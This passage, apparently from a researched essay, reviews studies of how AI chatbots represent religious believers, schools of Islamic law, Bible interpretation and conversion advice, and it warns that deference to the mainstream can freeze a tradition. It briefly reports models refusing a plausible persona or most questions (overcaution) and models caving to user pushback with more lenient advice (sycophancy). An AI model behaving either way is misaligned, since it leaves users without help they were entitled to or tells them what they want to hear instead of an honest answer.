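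Asking the models to predict a person's answer helped most on questions about religion. On a scale from 0 to 1, it brought GPT-5.4 about 0.38 closer to real people on religiosity, and Qwen did nearly as well. The models were much worse at judging how much people trust institutions or what they think about democracy. They improved more for Jordan, Egypt, India and China than for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than fine distinctions among similar countries.

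That is partly reassuring, because a secular default seems to be the easiest part of the leaning to remove. But the difference between a Hanafi jurist and a Shafi'i one is much finer than the difference between Jordan and Britain. If the pattern carries over, a model steered to answer as one of them would sound convincingly Muslim but often get the school wrong.

Writing the prompt in another language made almost no difference. A woman who asks a question in Arabic without saying whose view the model should represent will probably get something close to the default answer. Jais, the Arabic-focused model from the Gulf, represented the three Arab countries less accurately than all four general models whenever the prompt named the country, although its small size may be the reason.

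Asking a model to predict how someone would answer worked better than asking it to answer as that person in all 13 settings for GPT and Gemini and in 11 for Qwen, but in only seven for Claude. So "What would a Hanafi jurist say?" may be a better prompt than "Answer as a Hanafi jurist". It also makes the reply an explicit claim about other people, which the user can check.

Wedgwood and colleagues don't assume that an answer is correct because it closely matches a population's opinion. A model that matched Jordanian opinion perfectly would also reproduce any errors in it.

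### Caricature

A model can get a country's average roughly right and still misdescribe the people in it. Researchers distinguish flattening, which makes groups look more alike than they are, from caricature, which makes them look more different.

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how well models preserve the differences between countries. They had four open models each simulate 300 people from each of six countries, including Kenya and Germany. For each survey question, they measured how far each country's distribution of answers was from the average of all six, then divided the simulated figure by the real one. A result of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do.

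When the prompt said only where a person was born and lives, the result on World Values Survey questions was between 184% and 461%. Detailed invented biographies had the opposite effect, with results between 14% and 28%. But the software that generated those biographies assigned beliefs and personalities without regard to country, so some of that flattening came from how the biographies were written.

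Daryani and colleagues found no such exaggeration. If anything, Claude and Qwen placed countries too close together. Their models were stronger, but the method probably matters too. Suppose 60% of Kenyans and 40% of Germans agree with a statement. A model that has learned these figures can report them when asked what share of each country agrees. If it instead plays 300 Kenyans and 300 Germans and gives each the most likely answer, all the Kenyans agree and all the Germans disagree. A chatbot speaking as a single believer is much like one of those simulated Kenyans.

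Larger models seem to have the same problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama models the age, sex, education and other details of real survey respondents, and asked for the answers those people would give. They calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains, from 0% (knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer) to 100% (knowing the group is enough to predict it exactly). Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but explained 60% to 69% of it in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5% and the highest simulated figure was about 67%.

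Those are the most extreme cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically overstated a group's influence by about ten percentage points. Still, the larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one, and often more. On the World Values Survey, no model guessed more than 28% of individual answers correctly, while simply picking the most common answer for each demographic group was correct about 39% of the time.

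The models did much better when Chen and colleagues asked them to estimate the spread of opinion. For a religious question, this suggests asking how Muslims' views on polygamy differ before asking what a Muslim thinks of it. The first question at least prompts the model to mention that Muslims disagree.

### The devout reformer and the secular traditionalist

A model that assumes people's identity determines their views will misrepresent reformers most, because reformers hold views that people expect from somebody else. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona incongruous when one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. In American survey data, 44.5% of people who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical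 of the other side.

Liu and colleagues told models a person's group and opinion, asked for statements the person would make, and had GPT-4 judge whether each statement supported that opinion. About 88% of the statements did when the opinion was typical of the group, and 78% did when it wasn't, a gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was wider for political groups, at 93% against 76%. The models sometimes wrote the group's usual opinion even when the prompt specified the opposite.

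The study tested Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5, so the 9.7 points describe the models of early 2024, not today's. It also found that a model's own multiple-choice answer on an issue matched the side it was easier to steer toward only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. For those models, at least, a default leaning was almost useless for predicting how they would speak for someone else.

Two years later, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, using newer but still small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used real respondents from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and counted a case as incongruous when the person's answer differed from their group's usual answer, which was true of 61% of the 9,106 cases.

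Without special training, the models correctly guessed 27% to 28% of the incongruous answers and about 29% of the others. The gap had nearly vanished, mainly because the models did badly on both. The task was also harder than in 2024 because the models had to work out the unusual opinion from a short background, whereas the 2024 prompt stated it outright.

Chu and colleagues' own training method raised accuracy on incongruous answers to between 34% and 38%. They report the largest gains in religion and politics, but their results for religion don't support this. After training, all three models scored about 18% on religious questions, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options, and Llama had scored slightly higher before training. Some of the political figures also conflict, since Llama's accuracy is 48% overall but only 18% and 12% on the two groups that make up that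 total. The study is therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem for religious believers.

Some models refuse to play an unlikely person at all. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a role-play model that refused to be an accountant with no education because "The profile contains contradictory elements". That example is extreme, but a model can also resolve a supposed contradiction by dropping one half of it without saying so.

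Suppose a chatbot has to speak for a Muslim woman who prays five times a day and believes that the Quran's ideal is monogamy. It could wrongly have her defend the classical rulings, because devout Muslims usually support them. Or it might have her argue for monogamy from equality and personal choice, when her own reasons are verse 4:129 and the justice of God. The second mistake is especially unfair to reformers, because it makes a conclusion they reached from inside Islam look borrowed from liberals.

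A secular traditionalist has the reverse problem. Imagine a man in the same community who no longer believes in God but wants his children to marry within the community and expects them to defer to their grandfather. A model speaking for him could easily portray him as a believer, or as relaxed about marriage because he isn't one. Either way, it would miss his reason, which is loyalty to the people who raised him.

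None of these studies tested either person, but other work suggests the mistakes are likely. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites findings that models answer "too consistently" when they simulate people, and that neither persona prompts nor further training on survey answers reproduced how real people's values go together in the World Values Survey.

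Spelling out each value may help a model represent a culture. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a model write a character for each of 93,312 combinations of ten values, including religiosity, gender equality and ideas about raising children. Without a character, the model they tested gave secular, self-expressive answers. When it played the characters, its answers covered much more of the cultural map than real countries do.

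A model can move away from its default position when the prompt describes a person in enough detail. But the prompt has then supplied the opinions, so the result shows only that the model follows a description, not that it knows what devout reformers think. A user who wants to learn what they think can't write such a prompt, because writing it requires already knowing.

### Countries are not traditions

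A model's answers can fall within 0.09 units of Iran's average position on the map even if the model has no information about what the seminaries of Qom teach. Accurate answers for Brazil and inaccurate ones for Thailand also don't show how well a model represents Catholicism and Buddhism, since Catholics in Brazil and Poland differ from each other on many of the same questions.

Researchers could use existing data to better measure how accurately models speak for a religious group. The World Values Survey records people's religion and how often they attend services, so researchers could compare the answers a model gives when speaking for Brazilian Catholics who go to Mass every week with the answers those Catholics gave.

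Few studies have yet tested how accurately models speak for religious groups. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports one such test from Bangladesh, in which models played characters defined by religion, gender or political affiliation. Real people's answers to culturally specific questions were rated higher than the models' answers in every category. But the ratings measured how people perceived the characters, so a character could seem convincing and still misstate a doctrine.

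Surveys also record conclusions without the arguments for them. The World Values Survey asks whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A Muslim who follows ibn Ashur and wants the state to ban the practice might answer "never", and so might one who follows Wadud and refuses to apply verse 4:34 literally. Their answers would be identical, although they disagree about what a believer may do with a verse. A model could predict both answers perfectly and still attribute one person's reasons to the other.

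Conversely, a model might badly misjudge how many Jordanians approve of polygamy and still report Shafi'i law on the subject accurately, because it can learn the law from jurists' books.

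## How models answer religious questions

Several teams have tested models' answers to religious questions. They found that models often leave religion out, favour some faiths over others, give one school's view as the whole tradition's, or get religious law wrong. These faults are separate from covertly introducing reformist readings, and a chatbot could have either problem without the other, though a critic could take any of the faults as a sign of secular or Western bias.

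### Leaving religion out

In May 2026, researchers from four American universities with religious ties (Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva) released a set of tests called the AllFaith Benchmark. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tests, in which 27 models answered 150 everyday ethical questions, such as how to recover from heartbreak and whether friends may lie to each other. None of the questions was explicitly about religion. Another model checked each answer for any mention of a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader. A single mention earned full marks. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

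The researchers call this omissive bias, a consistent failure to mention a relevant perspective. To find out when people think religion is relevant, they had 1,125 Americans rate 343 questions on whether an answer would refer to it. The ratings averaged about 3 on a five-point scale, or "maybe". They then kept only the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers, so the figure of 0.084 is a poor estimate of how often models mention religion in ordinary advice. Across all 343 questions, which give a fairer picture, models' mentions of religion correlated only weakly with people's expectations (r = 0.257).

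The survey also asked respondents what they would expect to hear in a conversation between two ordinary people. Someone might expect a neighbour to bring up God but prefer that a chatbot not do so.

Two of the published examples show how much depends on what counts as relevant. Many people expected religion in an answer to "How old is the universe?", and GPT-5.4 replied that it is about 13.8 billion years old. The researchers object that it left out creation narratives, but most users would probably say it had answered the question. The other example is more persuasive. A user who had made many mistakes in the past year asked what to do. GPT-5.4 suggested sorting the mistakes into groups, apologising, and writing a short personal rulebook, but did not mention repentance or confession. It did list a "spiritual advisor" among the people the user might talk to, which sounds like a religious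 leader. The researchers still present the answer as having no religious content, so the scoring may have been stricter than their description of it.

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily in abstract questions about death or truth than in practical ones about grief or marriage. Their figures for the 150 questions don't support this. Models scored relatively high on grief and on happiness, and lowest on personal ethics and on meaning and purpose. The rates in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* agree with those results. Models mentioned religion in 16% of answers about grief, 10% about family and forgiveness, and 5% about ethics, while people expected it 59%, 55% and 45% of the time. The paper's discussion puts grief near the bottom, but its theme names differ from those in the final benchmark, so it may describe the larger pool of questions or an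 earlier version. The rates are low for every theme, but the claim that they are lower for practical questions needs better evidence.

Nobody has shown that developers intended models to leave religion out of their answers. Wingate and colleagues suspect this is a by-product of training that rewards therapeutic or procedural advice. They found almost no mention of religion in the guidelines that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their models.

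Models' tendency to leave out Islamic scripture mostly disappears when the prompt identifies the user as a practising Muslim. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) contains 140 dilemmas based on a thirteenth-century collection of Quran verses and hadith, which are reports of what Muhammad said and did. In one, a user whose coworker keeps taking credit for her work wants to tell the team what the coworker is really like, which raises the sin of backbiting without naming it. When a dilemma gave no hint of Islam, seven general-purpose models cited the Quran or a hadith in 0–4% of their first answers. When the prompt added that the user was a practising Muslim, the same models did so in 64–98% of them.

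A woman who asks whether Islam allows her husband a second wife has little reason to worry that the model will leave Islam out, since her question names it. She has more reason to worry about which texts the model cites and how it interprets them, and the citation count measures neither.

Kadous and Olsen also tested Ansari, an Islamic assistant that looks up texts before it answers. A user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other had said kind things about him. Ansari cited a genuine hadith that allows a benevolent untruth to make peace, called the plan "highly praised" and wrote the invented messages. Kadous and Olsen treat this as a serious misapplication. But classical jurists disagreed about whether the concession covers outright lies or only ambiguous wording, so Ansari's answer arguably followed one side of an old dispute. Two other models served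 as judges in this test, and scholars have not yet reviewed the dilemmas or the verdicts.

The collection contains texts that Muslims of all the main schools read and accept. Kadous and Olsen chose it partly to keep ongoing disputes out of the test, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a passage as contested as verse 4:34.

Each user in *JaleesBench* also pushed back after the first answer. Some insisted that everyone says the act is fine, and others said the model would help if it cared about them. By the researchers' standard, every system gave worse advice on average after the pushback, and Ansari's score fell by about 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1 under each of these two kinds of pressure. A believer who argues hard enough may therefore get a more lenient answer. Someone reading only that answer could easily mistake the model's sycophancy for its developer's liberal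 values.

### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes another AllFaith test, in which a simulated user told 20 models that he had belonged to one religion all his life and now felt drawn to another. The test used 14 religious and non-religious identities, which gives 182 possible conversions. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings of a small sample agreed closely with those of six people.

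The researchers then averaged the ratings for joining each religion and subtracted the average for leaving it. On this measure the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism most, and agnosticism, atheism and the Jehovah's Witnesses least.

Press reports on this seem to contradict each other. Religion News Service (2026) described a bias toward Catholicism, and Deseret News (2026) wrote that models were negative toward agnosticism and atheism. But Christianity Daily reported that models favoured agnosticism most.

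Both accounts can be right, because the models encouraged people both to join non-theist positions and to leave them. According to Premier Christian News, models gave some endorsement in about 45% of responses, from cautious approval to explicit encouragement. A ranking with agnosticism first probably counts only encouragement to join. As an invented example, suppose agnosticism averaged 5.0 for joining and 5.5 for leaving, while Catholicism averaged 4.9 and 4.0. Agnosticism would rank first for joining, but its net score (joining minus leaving) would be −0.5 and Catholicism's +0.9. The actual results follow the same pattern. The odds that models supported joining were 17% lower for atheism than for Catholicism, and the odds that they supported leaving were 103% higher, so atheism's low rank comes mainly from how readily models approve of leaving it.

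The net scores also have to add up to zero across the 14 identities, because a reply about moving from Hinduism to Sikhism counts once as leaving and once as joining. Unless models treat every religion symmetrically, some scores must be negative, so a negative score need not mean hostility. The Jehovah's Witnesses' score does reflect something close to hostility, since models tended both to discourage joining and to encourage leaving.

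All 20 models had a positive net score for Catholicism and a negative one for the Jehovah's Witnesses. They agreed much less about most of the other traditions. Buddhism looks neutral on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Grok had the strongest preferences overall, and Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* lists Anthropic's and Meta's models as the least biased. Anthropic's models also tended to discourage conversion, regardless of what the person was converting to.

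Treating religions differently can be fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report that leaving was very hard on them psychologically, which is relevant to anyone thinking of joining. Israelsen and colleagues don't claim that the differences in treatment amount to bias, because religions vary in how much they demand and how they treat people who leave.

A few replies went further and judged one religion by another's beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past." Bahá'ís could agree, since they regard Krishna as one in a series of divine messengers that later included their own founder. Many Hindus would not accept that their religion is an earlier stage of someone else's. The reply resembles smuggling because a user could easily take it as a neutral description.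 But the imported belief is Bahá'í and has no particular connection to liberalism. GPT-5.4 similarly told a Protestant to compare the Jehovah's Witnesses' teachings with early Christian belief, and listed the doctrines, such as the Trinity, on which the Witnesses depart from historic Christianity.

The ranking fits poorly with the idea that models simply prefer liberal religion. The Catholic Church does not ordain women or marry same-sex couples, yet every model favoured it on this measure. Atheists are more liberal than most believers in the United States, but they came near the bottom. Perhaps models have learned that joining a large, familiar institution is respectable and joining a small, strict one is risky.

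Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training is crucial. Differences between models, including how each treats particular religions, account for about 36% of the variation in ratings, and they doubt that training text alone could produce differences that large. But companies also choose their training text, so those choices could explain the differences too.

### One way of reading the Bible

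The clearest case of a foreign outlook in religious answers comes from a small study of Bible apps, and the outlook was conservative. *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such apps favour particular Christian traditions. In this pilot study for the Bible Society, a British charity, the researchers gave four apps six questions on which Christians disagree, including what the Bible teaches about equality between men and women. They also disguised the user's location to see whether the theology changed with the country.

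Rees Green's *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society* quotes the society's report as finding a "conservative evangelical bias" in the apps it studied. Evangelicals are Protestants who emphasise personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. According to Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*, the answers most often followed American evangelical approaches and regularly treated one approach as definitive. They seldom referred to historical, sacramental or tradition-based readings. Christian Today lists five chatbots, including ChatGPT, but the Bible Society's researchers count four apps.

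An Orthodox Christian in Ethiopia who asks such an app what a passage means could therefore get an American Protestant's answer presented as what the Bible says. This meets one condition for smuggling, because the answer misrepresents how much support the reading has. The evangelical reading comes from outside the tradition if the tradition is taken to be Ethiopian Orthodoxy, but not if it is taken to be Christianity as a whole.

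The app makers may have wanted evangelical answers, in which case their fault was not saying so. Otherwise the answers most likely came from the training text, since American evangelicals publish an enormous amount about the Bible in English. That would fit Ceron and colleagues' finding that Christianity was a typical subject of right-leaning documents. Six questions are too few to settle the matter, and it would help to know in detail how the apps answered the one about men and women. Still, the study is a useful warning against equating "Western" with "liberal".

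### The schools of Islamic law

Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and regard all four as legitimate. The schools often rule differently on the same act. For example, the Maliki school recommends that men pray the five daily prayers in congregation, while the Hanbali school requires it of each man.

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tested whether models favour one school of Islamic law when the schools disagree. It gave 26 models 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic without saying which school the user followed. Each of the four options was a different school's correct ruling, so a model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time and the Arabic-focused models chose the Hanafi ruling 32–33% of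 the time.

It seems clear that the models share no favourite school, but the size of their preferences is uncertain. The researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of models tested. But if GPT-5.1 chose one school for 35.6% of 800 questions, that result would be far beyond chance even after the correction, so the share, the test or the number of answers counted must be wrong. The researchers also suggest that the Arabic-focused models learned from Gulf texts in which Hanafi law predominates, which is doubtful because most Gulf states have historically followed the Hanbali or Maliki school.

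Abdelaal and colleagues sorted the answers to the 800 questions by school, but sorting them by strictness could provide a more relevant test. If a model regularly gave the most permissive of four equally authentic rulings, whichever school it came from, that would be good evidence that an outside value was influencing its answers.

A model that favours a school does not necessarily know it better. *Sacred or Synthetic* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge by naming a school and asking for its ruling. It asked 120 questions, mostly about worship but also about marriage and divorce, in both English and Arabic for each of the four schools, and compared the answers with a standard encyclopedia of Islamic law. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o and Fanar, a model built in Qatar, gave a fully correct answer.

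| School | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Arabic | Fanar, English | Fanar, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| Hanbali | 49% | 28% | 35% | 29% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 29% | 42% | 28% |
| Maliki | 37% | 26% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 46% | 28% | 37% | 28% |

In English, GPT-4o did much better on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. Atif and colleagues think this is because more Hanafi material is available online. They also say that they know the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries in their answer key, so the Hanafi questions may have had fewer errors. But that would have helped Fanar too, and Fanar did no better on Hanafi law than on Maliki law in English.

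The drop in Arabic surprised the researchers because the source was in Arabic and they had translated the questions into English. GPT-4o's partly correct answers rose from 38% to 53%, but its completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%, so the drop is less alarming than it looks. Human graders also agreed less often in Arabic, so some of the drop may be due to the grading.

Atif and colleagues then told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Muslim jurists have long considered it a virtue to admit doubt in this way. In English, GPT-4o still answered every question and got about 45% wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got only about 1% of the Arabic questions wrong, but it declined 90% of them, which made it of little use. This part of the experiment used just 48 questions in each language.

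These models are now old, and newer ones have far more knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89% on the legal questions in *IslamicMMLU*, which are all in Arabic. But multiple choice is easier than writing an answer, because a model can pick the right ruling from a list even if it would not have produced it.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of newer models, with 718 items drawn from 38 legal works written over some 1,200 years. In addition to the four Sunni schools, it covers the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam and the small Zahiri school. GPT-5, the best of the nine models tested, answered 68% correctly, and 21% of its answers contained invented or false material.

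Of the 38 books, ten are Hanafi, seven belong to the two Shia schools and two are Zahiri. Elmahjub and colleagues attribute this imbalance partly to which works have been digitised. A developer collecting training text would face the same shortage of digitised works, but would probably not have the researchers' rule that every school must be included.

Six of the nine models also accepted false premises more than 40% of the time. One question wrongly attributed a famous Hanafi work to the Maliki school and asked what was distinctively Maliki about it. Another asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for advance-payment contracts. He set six, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. A model can thus confirm a user's mistaken belief about a school in convincing legal language.

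GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a ruling 83% of the time but correctly listed a ruling's conditions only 44% of the time when the prompt included no worked examples. Reformist jurists often argue from the reason for an old ruling to a new one, while their opponents rely more on the exact rule. A model with this imbalance could argue the reformist case better than the classical one, even if nobody had trained it to favour reform. Some of the gap comes from the test, though, because the questions about reasons often stated the ruling and hinted at the answer.

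### Why these failures are not imported reform

The woman's question about a second wife shows how the four failures differ from importing a reformist reading.

If she had described her marriage without mentioning Islam, a chatbot might have recommended a counsellor and never raised religion. This omission could leave her with a secular view of her problem. But the chatbot would not have attributed anything to Islam, so it would have offered no reading of the tradition that could be called reformist.

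A chatbot that favoured another faith might encourage her to leave Islam over the issue. This could harm her more than a slanted reading of verse 4:3, but the chatbot would not be proposing a change within Islam.

Favouring one school of Islamic law is easier to mistake for reform. Hanbali jurists let a bride stipulate in the marriage contract that her husband will not take a second wife, and end the marriage if he does. The other three Sunni schools generally don't enforce such a condition on its own. The Hanbali ruling is medieval, though a critic might suspect modern feminism if a chatbot told a bride that Islam gives her this right. The chatbot's mistake would be presenting one school's rule as the rule of all four. The Bible apps made the same mistake with a conservative outlook, which is another reason not to treat it as a sign of liberal influence.

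Errors can also sound reformist. A chatbot might tell a user that classical Islamic law requires a husband to get a judge's permission before he takes another wife. Classical jurists did not require this, though several modern states do. If the model had confused a recent statute with the older law, better sources would correct the error without any argument about the company's values.

Conversely, a developer could fix everything these researchers measured and still have a chatbot that presents a minority reading as the Islamic view. When the chatbot answered her with Abduh's argument for monogamy, it mentioned religion, stayed within Islam, quoted real verses and reported an argument that a real jurist had made. That answer would pass a test for omission or invented citations, and a test of the four classical schools might not cover it.

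### The missing test

Measuring imported reform directly would require scholars of a tradition to read models' answers and classify each interpretation as mainstream, minority or reformist. None of these studies did that, although several involved scholars. A professor at al-Azhar University in Cairo checked a sample of the *IslamicMMLU* questions for correctness, and two experts in Islamic law graded 140 *IslamicLegalBench* answers on the same basis.

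The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, asked seven models basic questions about Christianity, such as "What is the gospel?", and ranked the models by the quality of their answers, according to the Biblical Recorder. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, came first, and Meta's Llama came last. The ranking shows which answers these evangelicals liked, but they could have marked an answer down for being reformist, Catholic or just vague.

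A direct test could ask several models the same 50 questions many times each, choosing questions on which a tradition's scholars disagree, such as those about polygamy. Scholars who didn't know which model had written an answer would record which reading it gave and whether it accurately described how much support that reading has. The panel would need both reformists and traditionalists, because they would probably disagree about which readings are mainstream. The test would also need a comparison, such as human muftis' answers to the same questions, because giving reformist readings a third of the time might be typical of muftis in Tunis but very unusual in Riyadh.

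## How deference to the mainstream can freeze a tradition

A company that tries to prevent smuggling by having its chatbot always give a tradition's mainstream view must first decide whose view that is.

### Whose majority

The Catholic Church objects to condoms, hormonal pills and sterilisation, but it allows married couples to space their children by abstaining from sex on fertile days. Most American Catholics want a looser rule. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,787 American Catholics, in which 84% said the Church should allow birth control. Among those who attend Mass at least once a week, 72% agreed. The question didn't specify a method, but respondents probably had in mind the methods the Church objects to, since it already allows abstaining on fertile days.

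If a woman asks a chatbot what the Catholic Church teaches about the pill, the survey doesn't change the correct answer, because popes and bishops define Church teaching. If she asks what American Catholics think about the pill, the official answer would misrepresent most of them. An instruction to follow the mainstream doesn't help when her question could mean either, as when she asks whether a good Catholic can take the pill.

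Counting adherents can also produce two different majorities. In the United States, 59% of Catholics want the Church to ordain women as priests, but 56% of weekly Mass-goers, who make up about three in ten Catholics, say it should not. The chatbot's answer would therefore depend on whether its developer counted everyone who identifies as Catholic or only regular worshippers. It would also be risky to assume that opinion is becoming more liberal, since support for women priests was 64% a year earlier.

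Anyone who tries to measure a chatbot's bias faces the same ambiguity. In a hypothetical example, 90% of a tradition's classical texts support a strict reading of some rule, as do 70% of its present authorities and 45% of its adherents. A model gives the strict reading in 60% of its answers.

| What the critic counts | Support for the strict reading | Model's rate compared with that support | How the model looks |
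|---|---|---|---|
| Classical texts | 90% | 30 points lower | Reformist |
| Present authorities | 70% | 10 points lower | Slightly reformist |
| Living adherents | 45% | 15 points higher | Traditionalist |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Using accurate figures, a scholar of the classical texts could accuse the company of importing liberal values, and a sociologist with survey data could accuse it of siding with the clergy. A researcher who reports a reformist bias therefore needs to name the baseline and explain why it suits the question users asked.

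Suppose the company responds by telling the model always to give the more common of two readings. The strict reading then rises from 60% of answers to 100% if "more common" means more texts or authorities, and falls to zero if it means more adherents. Even a developer who cares only about the classical texts gets a distorted result, because the model no longer mentions the tenth of those texts that disagree.

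If an AI varied its answers so that each reading appeared in proportion to its support, both would stay in circulation, but most users see only one answer and so would hear only one reading. It would be better for each answer to describe the split, saying that nearly all the classical texts and most of today's scholars support the strict reading, while believers are about evenly divided.

### Keeping a record of the losing side

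The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic teachings compiled around 200 CE, contains many opinions that the majority of rabbis rejected. The law follows the majority, but according to the tractate Eduyot (1:5), these opinions were recorded so that a later court could rely on a single rabbi's opinion if it preferred it.

Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* takes the passage to mean that a later court can overturn an earlier decision either by relying on a recorded minority opinion or by being greater than the earlier court in both wisdom and number. The second condition is very hard to meet, especially for people who revere earlier generations, so a recorded dissent might in practice be the only way to change a ruling. However, the commentary calls the passage "slightly cryptic" and notes that others explain it differently.

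In the next passage, which *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6* translates, Rabbi Judah gives almost the opposite reason. If a man says he received a certain teaching as tradition, others can tell him that he heard the refuted opinion of one individual. Here the record helps defend the majority's ruling.

Both reasons require people to know what the minority opinion was and that it lost. A chatbot that omits the minority opinion deprives reformers of a precedent and traditionalists of the means to recognise a rejected view when somebody repeats it. Rabbis would still study the Mishnah, so the people most at risk are those who know their tradition mainly through summaries.

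Muslim jurists call disagreement among qualified scholars *ikhtilaf*. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, describes it as an expected and often productive result of interpreting within reasonable bounds. Classical legal theory also distinguishes definitive evidence from presumptive evidence, so a jurist can follow a ruling while admitting that it is only probable. Ahmad argues that chatbots tend to make scholarly disagreement look like consensus, because developers optimise them to produce one fluent, coherent answer. A contested but well-established ruling, a weakly attested report about Muhammad and a complete invention can then sound equally certain.

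Ahmad surveys existing Islamic chatbots but doesn't measure how often this happens. Some are meant to be deferential. For example, the UAE Fatwa Council's chatbot answers common questions from a fixed collection of approved texts. Ansari, by contrast, offers several scholarly views. An official body may reasonably use a chatbot to publish its own rulings, since users know whose rulings they are getting. A general-purpose chatbot that presented the same rulings as "what Islam says" would be more likely to freeze the tradition.

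### Did Muslims stop reasoning for themselves?

*Ijtihad* is the effort a qualified jurist makes to discover God's law by reasoning from the sources. Its usual opposite is *taqlid*, accepting the doctrine of an established school. For much of the twentieth century, leading Western scholars taught that Muslims had given up ijtihad long ago. Joseph Schacht wrote that by about the year 900 jurists felt they had settled all the essential questions, and that they gradually agreed no one was still qualified to reason independently. This became known as the closing of the gate of ijtihad.

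A chatbot could do more to freeze Islam by repeating Schacht's account than by repeating any particular ruling. If the account were true, Abduh's argument for monogamy would be inadmissible whatever its merits, because Muslims would have agreed a thousand years earlier to stop making such arguments. The user would also be getting the idea of a frozen Islam partly from European scholarship.

Hallaq (1984), in *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, called this history "entirely baseless and inaccurate". From a chronological study of the legal sources, he concluded that jurists capable of ijtihad existed at nearly all times, and that they used it to develop the law after the schools had formed. He found no mention of a closed gate before about 1100. When the claim appeared, jurists disagreed about it too much to reach the consensus Schacht described.

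Hallaq also rejected the idea that jurists had set the qualifications impossibly high. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, required jurists to know the 500 Quran verses relevant to law but not to memorise them. For hadith, a reliable copy of one of the standard collections was enough. A jurist who wanted to rule only on a case of divorce needed to know only the relevant methods and texts. Under legal theory, at least one qualified jurist had to perform ijtihad on new cases on the community's behalf. The theory also held that a jurist who reached the right answer would receive two rewards in heaven, and one who tried and got it wrong would receive one.

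That attitude to error is generous, but it doesn't allow reformers to reopen every question. Al-Basri, an eleventh-century theorist, held that no jurist could reinvestigate a case that already had a ruling, and al-Ghazali wanted jurists to avoid departing from established law. Polygamy and wife-beating already have rulings, so a reformer who appeals to ijtihad on either must also argue that circumstances have changed enough to create a new case, or that these limits on jurists were themselves a mistake.

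Jurists also limited whose disagreement counted. The Zahiri school rejected reasoning by analogy and gradually lost its place in Sunni Islam. Hallaq notes that tenth- and eleventh-century books on juristic disagreement excluded Zahiri views when determining the consensus. A chatbot could therefore reproduce a tradition's own record of dissent perfectly and still omit dissenters whom earlier scholars had removed.

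Some Muslims have described a decline much like the one Schacht described. Taha J. al 'Alwani, who chaired the Fiqh Council of North America, wrote that "the sun set on true ijtihad" and that imitation replaced it, with scholars writing commentaries on commentaries. The abstract of the 2001 version of *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?* also acknowledges that the number of respected practitioners fell from the sixteenth century onward and that the belief in a closed gate gained ground, although jurists continued the practice under other names. Hallaq's evidence against a formal closure around 900 is strong, but it doesn't rule out al 'Alwani's complaint that later jurists were too timid.

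### What a deferential chatbot would have said in 1955

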